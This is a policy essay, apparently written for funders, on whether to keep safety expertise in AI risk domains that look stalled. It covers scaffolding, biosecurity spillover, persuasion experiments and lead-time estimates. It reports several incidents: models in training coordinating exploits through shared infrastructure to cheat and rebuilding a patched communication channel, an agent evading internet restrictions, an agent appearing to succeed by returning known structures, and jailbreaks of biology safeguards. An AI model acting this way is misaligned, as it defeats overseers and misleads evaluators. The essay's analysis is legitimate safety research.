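Developers of large models control this route because it depends on training with images. The warning was fairly long in this case, since the gap between text and images lasted about a year and models were visibly getting better at interpreting pictures. But only an evaluator with laboratory questions and expert scores for comparison could tell when that general improvement had reached laboratory work. An institute that stopped testing biology in 2024 because models were poor with photographs would have missed the change.

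### Better scaffolds

Engineers can also revive a capability by giving the same model a better scaffold. On SWE-bench, a public test of real software problems, AISI compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the strongest agents from outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

AISI also found that a new model in a basic scaffold historically did not match the previous generation's best agent. Today's best agent is therefore a rough guide to what ordinary use of a later model may achieve. The gap between the best agents and models in basic scaffolds has recently narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds are becoming less important, the test is running out of hard problems, or developers haven't had time to build scaffolds for the newest models.

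There is a similar result in cyber, on a smaller scale. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving an agent's instructions, tools and structure, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same model. The improved agent also needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker with a similarly improved agent could make about eight attempts with the tokens previously needed for one.

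ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect can be. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize also ran it in a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. There Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the second setup, which TNW notes is 34 points above its maximum-effort score in the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two features in July. They helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol complete all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

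Outside teams had found some of this ability even earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 38.1% on 4 May for DreamTeam, a system in which six AI roles share files and build a working model of each game. Another entry reached 63.1% on 18 May. The teams reported these scores themselves, on public demonstration games they could study beforehand, so the scores are not comparable with the official ones. ARC Prize's own adaptation of a general-purpose agent scored only 5.2% on the demonstration games, which suggests that tailoring mattered a lot. Even so, the best outside result appeared more than three months before Astra reached a similar score on the Standard setup.

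A flat score from a model in a basic scaffold is weak evidence that a capability has stalled. Anyone who can use a model can build a scaffold for it, including a criminal, and AISI's two weeks suggest that the public might get almost no warning. But evaluators can do the same work first, and by putting serious effort into scaffolds for a domain that looks stalled, they can find out whether the ability is already there.

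### Spillover from a faster domain

The case for following growth is strongest if risk domains are separate, so that fast progress in hacking and software leaves biology unchanged. Luca Righetti, Kamile Lukosiute and James Black think coding skill has weakened that separation. They explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, that biosecurity specialists used to divide the risk in two. Chatbots might help novices by making knowledge easier to obtain, and specialised biological AI models might help experts do things that had been impossible. A coding agent could connect the two by helping someone modify or build a harmful biological tool and so get round its safeguards.

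In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested part of this idea by asking whether coding agents could rebuild three published biological AI tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). The agents approached or matched the originals on narrow functions of two of the tools. None convincingly reproduced the third, which was the most complex. One agent seemed to score well on it, but it had returned known structures instead of building a working tool.

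The result doesn't show that an agent could build a dangerous tool. Three tools are a small sample, each score covered only part of what the original does, and the agents may have remembered some of the published work from training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of such recall for one of the tools. They also note that withholding a tool's code no longer guarantees control over the tool's capabilities. They expect agents to get better at rebuilding tools even without training for that task, because developers are investing in models that assist with scientific research and AI development.

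The Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that build the agents, raised the same concern in July 2026. It warned that an AI agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that testers would not see in either one alone. An evaluator who tests biology knowledge and software skill separately could therefore find nothing alarming in biology while the combination was becoming more dangerous.

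Coding skill does less for science when researchers cannot tell whether the resulting software is any good. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated and sped up ageing research programs. Much of the work then shifted from writing code to checking whether the results were right, and the agents could not judge the science themselves.

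Physical barriers also remain, and policy can strengthen or weaken some of them. DNA suppliers, for instance, can screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to Carter Musheno's CSIS article, the United States issued a framework for such screening in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. If such barriers weakened, a biological capability that had long seemed harmless could start to matter without any advance in AI.

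Hacking skill has also contributed to loss of control, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. There were warnings weeks earlier, according to a timeline cited by CSIS. Models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to hack. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel.

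Progress in a fast domain can spill over into a slower one without any new decision by people working there. Ordinary commercial work on coding agents and research assistants can be enough. People can see this coming by watching the fast domain, but someone with expertise in the slow domain still has to recognise what the new skill makes possible there. The need for that expertise weakens the case for moving all funding for biologists to cyber, though spillover also means that some money spent on understanding coding agents helps biosecurity.

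### How often a stall ends

These examples are all revivals, and choosing them that way makes revival look common. The best evidence that a capability can stay stalled is the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference. By then, models had been outscoring experts on written biology questions for more than a year. Someone who favours following growth can reasonably say that the trial's outcome, which is much closer to real harm than a quiz score, hadn't changed.

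But a trial of that size could miss even a large effect. For example, if 10% of novices would finish the procedure without AI and 20% would finish with it, a standard statistical test with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference less than half the time. The trial also used models from the first generation to beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, so any benefit from that skill might appear only in a later trial. For now, the trial gives some reason to doubt whether written tests justify alarm about biological risk, but it provides little evidence about models released since.

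Progress is also less even than the averages suggest. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Chance would produce some apparent declines even between equally good models, and AISI has not yet published the analysis behind the figure, so it is unclear how many of the declines are real. If many are, a capability can get worse while the average for its domain rises. A developer's next model might then be weaker at one dangerous skill, and a funder shouldn't assume that every stalled capability will take off.

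A funder would most like to know the base rate, meaning the share of stalled capabilities that revive within, say, two years. Neither AISI nor ARC Prize gives one. They report the revivals they saw, while tests whose scores stay flat attract less attention and may go out of use. To estimate a base rate, somebody would have to list every dangerous capability that looked stalled on a given date and check later whether each had revived.

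The Inverse Scaling Prize comes closest to measuring how often stalled capabilities revive, because it chose its eleven tasks from smaller models' results. Six later recovered in a larger model. That rate is high, but entrants had picked the tasks for their odd behaviour, and none was a dangerous skill that needs materials or practice. The result supports taking revival seriously, though a funder can't use it to judge whether the yearly chance of revival in biology is nearer 5% or 50%.

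### Why a fast trend may slow

Rapid growth in AI has depended on rapid growth in computation, which requires chips, electricity and money. Developers can buy more chips and electricity, but factories and power stations take years to build, and spending can't keep multiplying forever. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

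Part of Ord's argument is that reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale as its share of training computation grows. If it uses 1% of a model's training computation, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Gains that took little extra computation while reinforcement learning was small would then take as much as those from any other kind of scaling. This matters especially for cyber and software, the domains that have probably gained most from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

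Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been more optimistic about the physical limits. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined power, chips, data and the delay in moving information between chips, and concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model that exceeds GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Electricity was the tightest constraint. Epoch's index of general capability has also risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But steady growth up to 2026 can't refute a forecast about 2027, and enough electricity for a larger model doesn't guarantee that the model will improve as much as the last one did. Ord and Epoch could both be right if developers build much larger models that improve less.

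Long tasks also cost more, both to run and to train on. AISI estimates that a job that would take a person a week requires billions of tokens. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against the Zero Energy network, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, which a criminal could afford for a valuable target. Training is far more expensive because a model has to make many attempts. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 such jobs, with ten attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $230 million at that price, although a developer running its own model would pay less than a customer. Cheaper tokens and more efficient models may offset the expense, as they have so far.

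Checking results may also become harder as jobs get longer. A program can test a short piece of code in seconds, but a project lasting weeks involves choices about what to build, and a failure may appear only at the end. If the fast domains are fast because their results are easy to check, they could slow when the remaining improvements depend on judgement. This may affect hacking less than software engineering, because even after a long attack it is clear whether the attacker controls the network.

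Developers can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering training and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access.

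These pauses followed security failures, so the growth in hacking skill gave companies a reason to slow down. The pauses don't seem to have changed the trend much, since AISI's Zero Energy results came afterwards. A voluntary pause ends when the company decides its safeguards are good enough, and competitors need not join in. A funder who counted on pauses would need evidence that they last longer than a few weeks.

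If frontier growth slowed, the danger already reached would remain and spread. AISI notes that the cost of developing a model of a given ability has historically fallen quickly. In July 2026 it found that freely downloadable models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Freely available models would therefore keep improving for some months after a frontier slowdown, and criminals who had never had access to the best systems would get comparable ones. If cyber specialists moved to another domain as soon as the growth rate fell, they would leave while the number of capable attackers was still rising.

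## Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion can be used to check in hindsight whether it would have been worth keeping specialists in a domain that looked stalled. Between 2024 and 2026 Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University who later also worked at AISI, led three rounds of experiments on political persuasion. The first suggested that AI's persuasiveness was close to a ceiling. The next two found large gains that the first could not have detected. While the second round was under way, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it measures before releasing a model.

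### Single messages

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether bigger language models persuade better (*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, 2024). They had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues, then recruited 25,982 American adults. Some read a model's message, some read one written by a person, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said how much they agreed with the policy.

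A message from a model of average size moved agreement by 5.8 percentage points. Each doubling of a model's parameter count added about 0.9 points, so going from 100 billion to 200 billion parameters added only about as much as going from one billion to two. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the test, did not do significantly better than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model significantly beat the human writers.

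The researchers also worked out why size helped at all. They scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. After they controlled for that score, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. The strongest models already had the top score, so making them bigger seemed unlikely to make them much more persuasive.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* appeared in PNAS in March 2025. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers worked, said the "AI persuasion apocalypse may not be imminent", at least not from bigger models alone. The paper found diminishing returns to model size, not a slowdown over time, and the researchers had trained none of the models to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that their ceiling of about 12 points applied only to single messages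 and might be too low for models with such training.

### Conversation and training

The second round tested conversations instead of messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The paper was posted in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December.

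Across all the conditions, a conversation shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points. The table shows how much different changes added.

| Change | Added shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
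| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, for open models | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

As in 2024, model size had only a modest effect on persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in OpenAI's post-training, yet the gap between them was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the added persuasiveness was intended or a side effect.

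The "second model" in the table is a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the small open model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

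Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive AI models and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. But their own setup depended on a commercial model, because they used GPT-4o, which they had trained through OpenAI's service, to choose the replies. A propagandist would need a substitute for it, and tens of thousands of conversations with measured results to train that substitute.

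The best persuaders made many checkable claims but were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since explicitly telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

### Debaters and canvassers

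Neither round had compared AI with expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed a British policy issue by text and did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

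| Human persuaders | Number | Shift by humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied how much each of their conversations had persuaded people, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

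Holding the AI to human length and speed did close the gap. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and hardly at all from a better understanding of people. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

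In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had long collected donations for the charity.

All these results come from text conversations between strangers, many of whom take paid surveys regularly. A friend, a doctor or a politician speaking in person might be more persuasive than the debaters were, and a person who hadn't agreed to a conversation might ignore the AI.

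### OpenAI's decision in April 2025

OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion more than a year before those results appeared. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out which capabilities it measures before release and what safeguards they require. The beta version tracked four categories, including persuasion. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

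OpenAI's stated reason for excluding persuasion was that its framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion risks do not fit. It did not say that persuasion had stalled. It added that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

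Critics objected at the time. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that persuasion was not even a "research category", the framework's lower tier for risks that need more study before OpenAI can track them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

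The timing of the new framework looks awkward in retrospect. OpenAI published it about a month after the PNAS paper and less than three weeks after the date of the more persuasive GPT-4o version. Three months later, Hackenburg's team reported how much more persuasive that version was. Testing persuasion at each release might have detected the increase, but only if the tests had used conversations.

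Even so, OpenAI could accept all the later numbers and keep its decision. The framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. An AI that beats champion debaters makes it easier to argue that the risk is new, but doesn't show that it could cause thousands of deaths. The better objection is to defining severity by deaths and dollars. A manipulated election could do lasting damage to a country without killing anyone or causing a financial loss that anybody could calculate, so the threshold would miss it. Data on how fast the capability is growing can't settle that dispute, because it is about values.

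### A revival or the wrong test?

One way to read this history is that post-training revived progress in persuasion after it had stalled. Making models bigger had nearly stopped making them more persuasive, and then OpenAI's post-training made GPT-4o about 40% more persuasive without making it larger. Reasoning training had roughly the same effect on models' performance on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

On the other reading, persuasion never stalled and the early test used the wrong format. In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a single message and by about 9 in conversation, without further training. The 2024 experiment could not have shown a stall anyway, because it compared models of different sizes at a single point in time.

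Testing in the wrong format better explains why persuasion looked flat in 2024, but post-training accounts for a real part of the later increase. Evaluators could have found the benefit of conversation in 2024 by testing the models they had in more formats. Finding the gain in the March 2025 version required continued testing of new models, because no test of the 2024 models would have revealed it.

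It is less clear that persuasion has kept growing since then. Frontier models shifted opinion by about 13.9 points in the first two experiments of the third round, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o in the second. But the 2026 models all used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best before, while the 11.8 average covers eight kinds of instruction, and this alone could explain the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues had also estimated in 2025 that the best combination of model, instructions and training would reach 15.9 points, more than the 2026 result. A funder who follows growth could reasonably conclude that persuasion made one jump and has been flat since the spring of 2025.

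### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

A sceptic can grant all of this and still say that nobody has measured any harm. AISI's own work supports that view. Around the 2024 general election, it surveyed 2,499 British adults and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. It then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that this held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

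That is good evidence against the fear that chatbots simply misinform voters. It is weaker evidence that they don't persuade voters, because the trials measured knowledge, and learning true facts that all favour one side can change a person's mind. AISI also notes that it tested a few models, in short sessions, in one country.

Newer reporting makes the result about knowledge less reassuring. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong registration deadline. Anthropic, whose Claude had one of the highest error rates, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers reached the model through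 its programming interface. The researchers said a check through the ordinary website gave similar results. However, these mistakes would do harm even if chatbots had no power to persuade.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. So a campaign would have to reach people repeatedly or shortly before they vote.

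Reaching voters is hard. Participants in the 2026 experiments on opinion were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that one firm working on real campaigns sent more than 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. Suppose, generously, that every point of shift in the experiments meant one changed vote per hundred conversations. Those 35,000 conversations would then change about 4,500 votes if held just before the election, and fewer than 700 if held ten months earlier. Even the larger number would matter only in a close race.

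But some voters now start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He chose the topic and kept going without being paid, so there was no need to find an audience. Most political use is more mundane. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of what users did in political conversations. Yet these models also persuade best by providing information. If chatbots do influence elections this way, the companies that train them will have most of that influence, and banning campaigners from using a product would not address it.

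### What leaving would have cost

If a funder had closed its persuasion programme after reading the PNAS paper in March 2025, it would have harmed nobody, as far as anyone has measured. It would also have saved only a modest amount. Paying participants £12 an hour for the third round's 18,978 conversations cost roughly £50,000, on top of the researchers' salaries and the experts' fees.

A funder who had left persuasion research in 2025 would have missed several findings, some of them reassuring. The researchers found that tailoring arguments to a person's characteristics adds little, which undercuts a common fear, and that most of the persuasive effect is gone within a year. They also found a possible safeguard, since a chatbot that must write at human speed and length loses its advantage over experts. Without this work, the funder would now know only the alarming finding that AI beats champion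 debaters, and would have no staff who could judge how much it matters.

This is a much stronger case for a small permanent team than for a large budget. The persuasion results give no reason to move many experts away from cyber, where AI has already contributed to real attacks.

A funder who hears that a capability is flat should ask what the testers varied. In 2024 they varied the size of the models but not the format or the training, which is where the gains were. The same question applies to the apparent pause since 2025. Hackenburg's team has not tested speech, repeated conversations over weeks, or decisions with more at stake than a £1 bonus, so the evidence for a pause covers only single text conversations so far.

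## How long it takes to build expertise in a risk domain

The persuasion researchers could move quickly from studying messages to studying conversations and then champion debaters because they already had a team, a method and tens of thousands of earlier conversations to learn from. A funder who had ended that work in 2025 and later wanted to resume it would have had to start again. How much that matters depends on *lead time*, the time from deciding to work on a risk domain to having usable tests, safeguards and experts in it. If lead time is a few months, a funder can safely follow growth and return to a stalled capability when it starts improving again, but if it is two years, the capability may become dangerous before the tests and safeguards are ready.

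The available figures cover single steps, such as hiring or running a trial, so anyone who wants a total has to piece it together.

### Hiring people and getting access

AISI shows how fast hiring can go. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, joined the British government in June 2023, the department responsible had one AI researcher. Eleven months later, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers (*Fourth progress report*, 2024). Most of them arrived between October 2023 and February 2024, when AISI added 23 researchers (*Third progress report*). By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

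Few organisations could copy this, because AISI had government money and the prime minister's support from the start. A new charity would probably have to apply for a grant. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, said in a 2025 call for proposals that it aimed to answer an expression of interest within two or three weeks and a full proposal within another three, so an applicant could wait about six weeks before the funder began to investigate the grant. The grants would last between six months and two years, so a team that hired at AISI's pace on the shortest grant would run out of money before it finished hiring.

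AISI's figures also show little about how long it takes to find specialists in a particular domain. The institute measured its progress by its staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which it said rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. A virologist with twenty years in the laboratory and none in AI would add nothing to that total. The fourth report doesn't divide the 30 researchers by field, and it gives no figure for security clearance, which staff need if they handle secret information about weapons or hostile states. Hogarth wrote only that he would leave readers to guess at the bureaucracy involved.

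Evaluators who study loss of control also need access to models that developers are still training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. By late September 2026, it had spent a couple of months preparing for that role.

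On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors employee-level access. The company signed agreements with four assessors nine weeks later, on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the agreements fall short of that promise.

Evaluators are already overstretched. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model, with capped usage. The article includes no estimate of how many more evaluators the field needs. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are turning to a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, for help, but nobody has settled who should pay them.

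More money would help, but *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) lists shortages of skilled researchers and of funds as separate obstacles. If a stalled capability started to grow again, the shortage of researchers would get worse, because every funder and company would notice at about the same time and try to hire the same few people.

### Building tests and running trials

AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy network and needed outside help. According to Help Net Security, the security company SpecterOps worked on the network and the NCSC reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the network took 15.4 hours.

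Harder cyber tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Each costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. EquiStamp would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

The nearest figure for biology is the time from a request for proposals to a test that governments were using, which was less than 17 months. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new tests of AI agents in November 2023. By the time a later call closed in April 2025, AISI and its American counterpart had used several of the resulting tests on models before their release, including LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. The same limit therefore applies to hacking.

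Evaluators also need to know how people do on the same tasks, and this takes more work as models improve because the tasks get longer. Suppose an evaluator wants three experts to complete each of twenty tasks. If each task takes an hour, that requires 60 hours of expert work. If each takes 40 hours, as it might once models can do a week's work, that requires 2,400 hours, or six weeks of work for ten experts. Experts who fail a task add to the total without providing a completion time. This may be why METR had timings for so few of its longest tasks.

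Laboratory trials take even longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-person trial that found no significant benefit from AI. The trial ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Before that session, the researchers also had to pilot the procedures, get ethical approval, recruit the participants and train them in laboratory safety.

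The trial also shows why a new team may need more than one attempt. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the main sequence of tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, or nine people in all, which was far too few for a useful comparison. Both groups had underestimated how hard the work is for novices. A second trial could allow for that, but it might take another eight months or more.

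Persuasion trials need no laboratory, but they take about as long as studies that do. Hackenburg's team posted the results of its second round about seven months after the first conversation. The team could start that round before the previous one ended because it was already in place.

### What early work on safeguards bought

The clearest evidence that early effort helps comes from biology. When AISI compared two models' safeguards against biological misuse, a publicly known attack broke the older model's safeguards in ten minutes. The newer model was released six months later, and breaking its safeguards took more than seven hours and required an expert to invent a new attack. In the meantime, several companies had trained their models to refuse more reliably, added monitors that check conversations as they happen, and started to find and fix such vulnerabilities faster.

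The six months is the time between two releases, and the companies may have taken longer than that to develop the defences. Some developers also invest more than others, and AISI found large differences between models released at about the same time. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of effort than about how quickly defences can be built. Seven hours is not much of an obstacle to a hostile state, though AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

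The same model's safeguards are often much easier to bypass outside biology, partly because companies design some monitors to catch only one kind of request. Companies can also refuse questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without upsetting many customers, because few people have an innocent reason to ask, whereas a request to find weaknesses in software may come from the person whose job is to fix them. Such safeguards may therefore achieve less in cyber than in biology for the same effort, which weakens the case for putting most safeguard work where growth is fastest.

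Good safeguards only delay misuse. AISI calls the period between defenders learning that a capability exists and criminals being able to use it cheaply the "adaptation buffer". Users can remove the safeguards from freely downloadable models, and on cyber tasks those models have trailed the best ones by about four to seven months. Safeguards on the best models would therefore give defenders roughly that much time. An institute that began hiring only when the best model became dangerous could still be looking for staff when the buffer ended.

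Some safeguards have to begin even earlier. AISI reports early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning certain dangerous skills by removing harmful material from its training data. It isn't yet clear how well this works, but an expert would have to choose what to remove before training began.

Other protections may need years of work. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical safety research by importance and by how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Tests for chemical and biological weapons, for hacking, and for deception and persuasion all scored well on both. The experts rated eight other areas as important but unlikely to advance much with that money and time. Two of these, methods for understanding a model's internal reasoning and control over who can access a company's systems, matter for loss of control. Only three or four experts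 rated each group of tests, so the scores are a rough guide.

The table collects the durations. None of them measures the lead time for a whole domain.

| Step | Domain | Duration | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for money | Any | About 6 weeks | Open Philanthropy's target times, before it investigates the grant |
| Hiring | Several | 11 months | AISI's growth from one researcher to more than 30 |
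| Getting access to models | Loss of control | 9 weeks | Altman's promise to OpenAI's first agreements |
| Building one test | Cyber | 5 months | AISI's Zero Energy network |
| Funding and building tests | Biology and cyber | Under 17 months | Call for proposals to use by governments |
| Running a trial | Biology | 8 months | First session to paper, for Hong and colleagues |
| Running a trial | Persuasion | 7 months | First conversation to paper, for Hackenburg's second round |
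| Improving safeguards | Biology | 6 months | Gap between the two models that AISI compared |

### When to start

A funder should start work on a domain no later than the moment when the time left before danger equals the lead time. If T is the time to danger and L is the lead time, the rule is:

start when T ≤ L

For a capability that is growing steadily, T follows from the time horizon. If H is the current horizon, D is the horizon at which serious harm becomes possible and d is the doubling time, then:

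T = d × log₂(D / H)

The numbers in the rest of this part are illustrative. Suppose a new team needs ten months to hire people and build its first tests, eight months to run a laboratory trial and six months to develop safeguards. If it takes these steps one after another, its lead time is 24 months. AISI took about ten months to complete the first step. It had one researcher in June 2023 and tested models for cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomous abilities in April 2024. A team could shorten its lead time by doing some steps at once, though waiting for security clearance could add to it.

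In the earlier cyber example, models can complete 2-hour tasks, and that length doubles every 4.7 months. They would reach 40 hours, where serious harm becomes possible, in about 20 months. A new team that needs 24 months would be ready about four months too late, even if it started today. It should have started when models could do tasks of about 70 minutes, which few people would have found alarming.

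A team that needs only eight months could wait another year, until models can do 12-hour tasks, if it trusts the growth rate. But if the figures for the larger token budget are right, only about four and a half months are left, and both teams are already late. Errors in the growth rate are common, so a cautious funder would start before the date the formula gives.

If a capability in some domain isn't growing, its doubling time is infinite, and so is the time to danger calculated from the formula. A funder who relied on the trend alone would never start building expertise in that domain.

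Suppose a stalled capability has a 15% chance of reviving each year, which gives it a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of reviving within three years. Suppose also that it becomes dangerous 12 months after it revives. If a funder waits for the revival before building a team, and the team takes 24 months to build, the capability will be dangerous for 12 months before tests and safeguards exist. If the funder has kept a small core team that cuts the lead time to eight months, the team will be ready four months before the capability becomes dangerous.

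The result depends heavily on the yearly chance of revival, which nobody knows. At 5% a year, the chance over three years is 14%, and at 50% it is 88%. A funder who believes the 5% figure could reasonably accept the risk of a gap.

The 12 months between revival and danger could also be an overestimate. The revival on ARC-AGI-3 took about three months. If danger came that quickly, the core team would be five months late and the new team 21 months late. The core team would still be ready 16 months sooner but would no longer prevent the gap.

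Time in this example also runs from when the capability revives, but people can act only once they notice. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister, in a letter published on 30 November 2026, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Some of those models may never be released. A core team that needs eight months has only four to spare, and all four could pass before any outsider had tested the new model.

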